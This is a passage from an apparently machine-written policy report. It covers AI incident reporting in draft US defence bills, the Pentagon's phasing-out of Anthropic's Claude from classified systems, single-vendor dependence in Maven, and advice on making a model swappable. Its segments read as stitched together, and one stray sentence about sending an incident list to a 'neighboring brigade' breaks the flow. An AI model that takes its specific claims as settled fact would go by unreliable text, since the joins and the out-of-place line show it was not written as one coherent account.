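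The program depends on people being willing to report. The draft protects service members, civilian employees and contractors who report in good faith, but only from penalties imposed "on the basis of that report alone". A contractor that reported a fault could still lose work if the Department cited the fault itself as the reason. Wiley Rein thinks some contractors might become more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government, and notes that the draft does not make clear who must report.

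The definition also depends on what the AI system did. Outdated data and a missed note reportedly caused the Minab school strike, and officials could argue that these were human failures even if software had passed along the old data. A program that excluded such cases would miss many of the most important failures, because people and software usually cause them together.

The Senate committee proposed a central repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, as part of its rules on autonomous weapons and AI. The House draft's main advantage is that it protects people who report. The Arms Control Association's account of the Senate proposal does not mention such protections.

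Neither proposal is confirmed to be in the negotiated bill. According to MeriTalk, the full committee's bill still included the House program. The House passed its version on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December with a statement that does not mention AI. The text's titles on procurement and research do not settle whether it includes either proposal, and the same is true of the Senate's rules on human judgment.

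Those titles do include some related measures. The U.S. House of Representatives text keeps the same subcommittee's section on cyber hardening of weapon platforms. In the House draft, that section extended near-real-time monitoring to at least three more platforms. The House text also includes a trial of automated tools for managing data security in AI systems. The supply assistant's office should keep its own list of incidents and send it to the neighboring brigade.

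### Removing Claude from classified systems

Withdrawal can follow a failed test or an expired approval. It can also follow a decision that has little to do with how well the system works, as happened with Claude. After a dispute between the Department and Anthropic over permitted uses, an order of 6 March 2026 gave the Department's components up to 180 days to remove the company's products. That period, counted from the date of the order, ended on 2 September.

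On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, told reporters including Vincent that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Unless the Department had granted exceptions or extensions, it had missed its own deadline. There is no public confirmation that it finished in September or since. Michael did not say what the 90% measured. If he was counting programs, the remaining 10% could include the largest or the hardest to convert.

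Michael said that all the work in Palantir's software, including the Maven Smart System, had moved "months ago". The Department had therefore replaced the language models in its main targeting software within about half a year of the start of the war with Iran. Such a replacement calls for nearly every test in the table above. The Department has not published results showing which tests it ran, or whether officers found the new models' mistakes as easily as the old one's.

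No published figures show how much money the move took, how many hours were lost or how many errors it caused. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster" than both. He was defending a decision he had helped to make, and he may have been comparing new models with versions of Claude that the Department had stopped updating. Grok's speed is also little evidence of its accuracy.

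The complaint from the unnamed official who prefers Claude at home is not good evidence of how much the change hurt staff's work either, because it was about GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. A useful measurement would compare the same staff doing the same classified task before and after the change.

Michael conceded that one of the Department's mistakes was that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". He said this would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its rivals. The dispute also showed that the Department could not stop using Claude at once without disrupting work that depended on it, which gave Anthropic some leverage and made the Department's threat to leave harder to carry out.

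The Department had also relied on a single supplier for GenAI.mil, which offered only Google's Gemini for nearly nine months. GenAI.mil now has three suppliers, and the Department has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks.

Even with more models, the Department still depends on a single company for Maven itself, which has absorbed several older systems. The Department needed months to replace a model inside Maven, and to replace the whole system it would also have to move the maps, the data feeds and more than 100,000 users.

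### Making a model replaceable

The supply assistant's office should send all requests through one small program that converts them into the form a particular model expects. Changing models then takes much less work, because the office rewrites that program and the prompt but keeps the planners' form, the database search and the check on the output table.

The office should store the data, the logs and the graded forecasts on systems it controls and in formats that other software can read. If it has fine-tuned the old model, it should keep the training examples, because they can be reused with another supplier's model and the fine-tuned weights cannot. The contract should require the supplier to hand over anything it still holds and delete its copies. Before anyone destroys encryption keys, somebody must save the logs that an investigator might need.

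The tests also have to work on more than one model. Comparing quantities of fuel is fairer than looking for an exact sentence, which would fail a model that gives the right answer in other words. With stored cases and automatic scoring, the office can run thousands of forecasts on a new model overnight. The trial with planners takes longer, because officers need practice with the new model before they can spot its typical mistakes.

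Congress may push in the same direction. The Senate committee's bill, in the text Bill Sponsor reproduces, has sections on competition in AI procurement, on alternative models for the Department's generative AI platform, and on a "functional bill of materials" for AI. It is unclear whether these sections survived either.

The office could also have a second model approved in advance. Switching to it might then take days instead of the six months a new authorization could need. Both models would have to be tested after every important change, which is a lot of work for a tool used by a dozen planners but reasonable for a targeting tool. The two models should preferably run on different providers' clouds, since one outage could otherwise stop both.

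The last resort is to work without AI, which is possible only if people still know how. The Senate committee's bill would require an assessment of how AI affects essential military skills, with a senior official in charge. The brigade can do a small version itself by having the planners use their old spreadsheet one day a month. The commander will then know roughly how much longer scheduling takes without the system, and whether the brigade needs more planners before it next goes to war.
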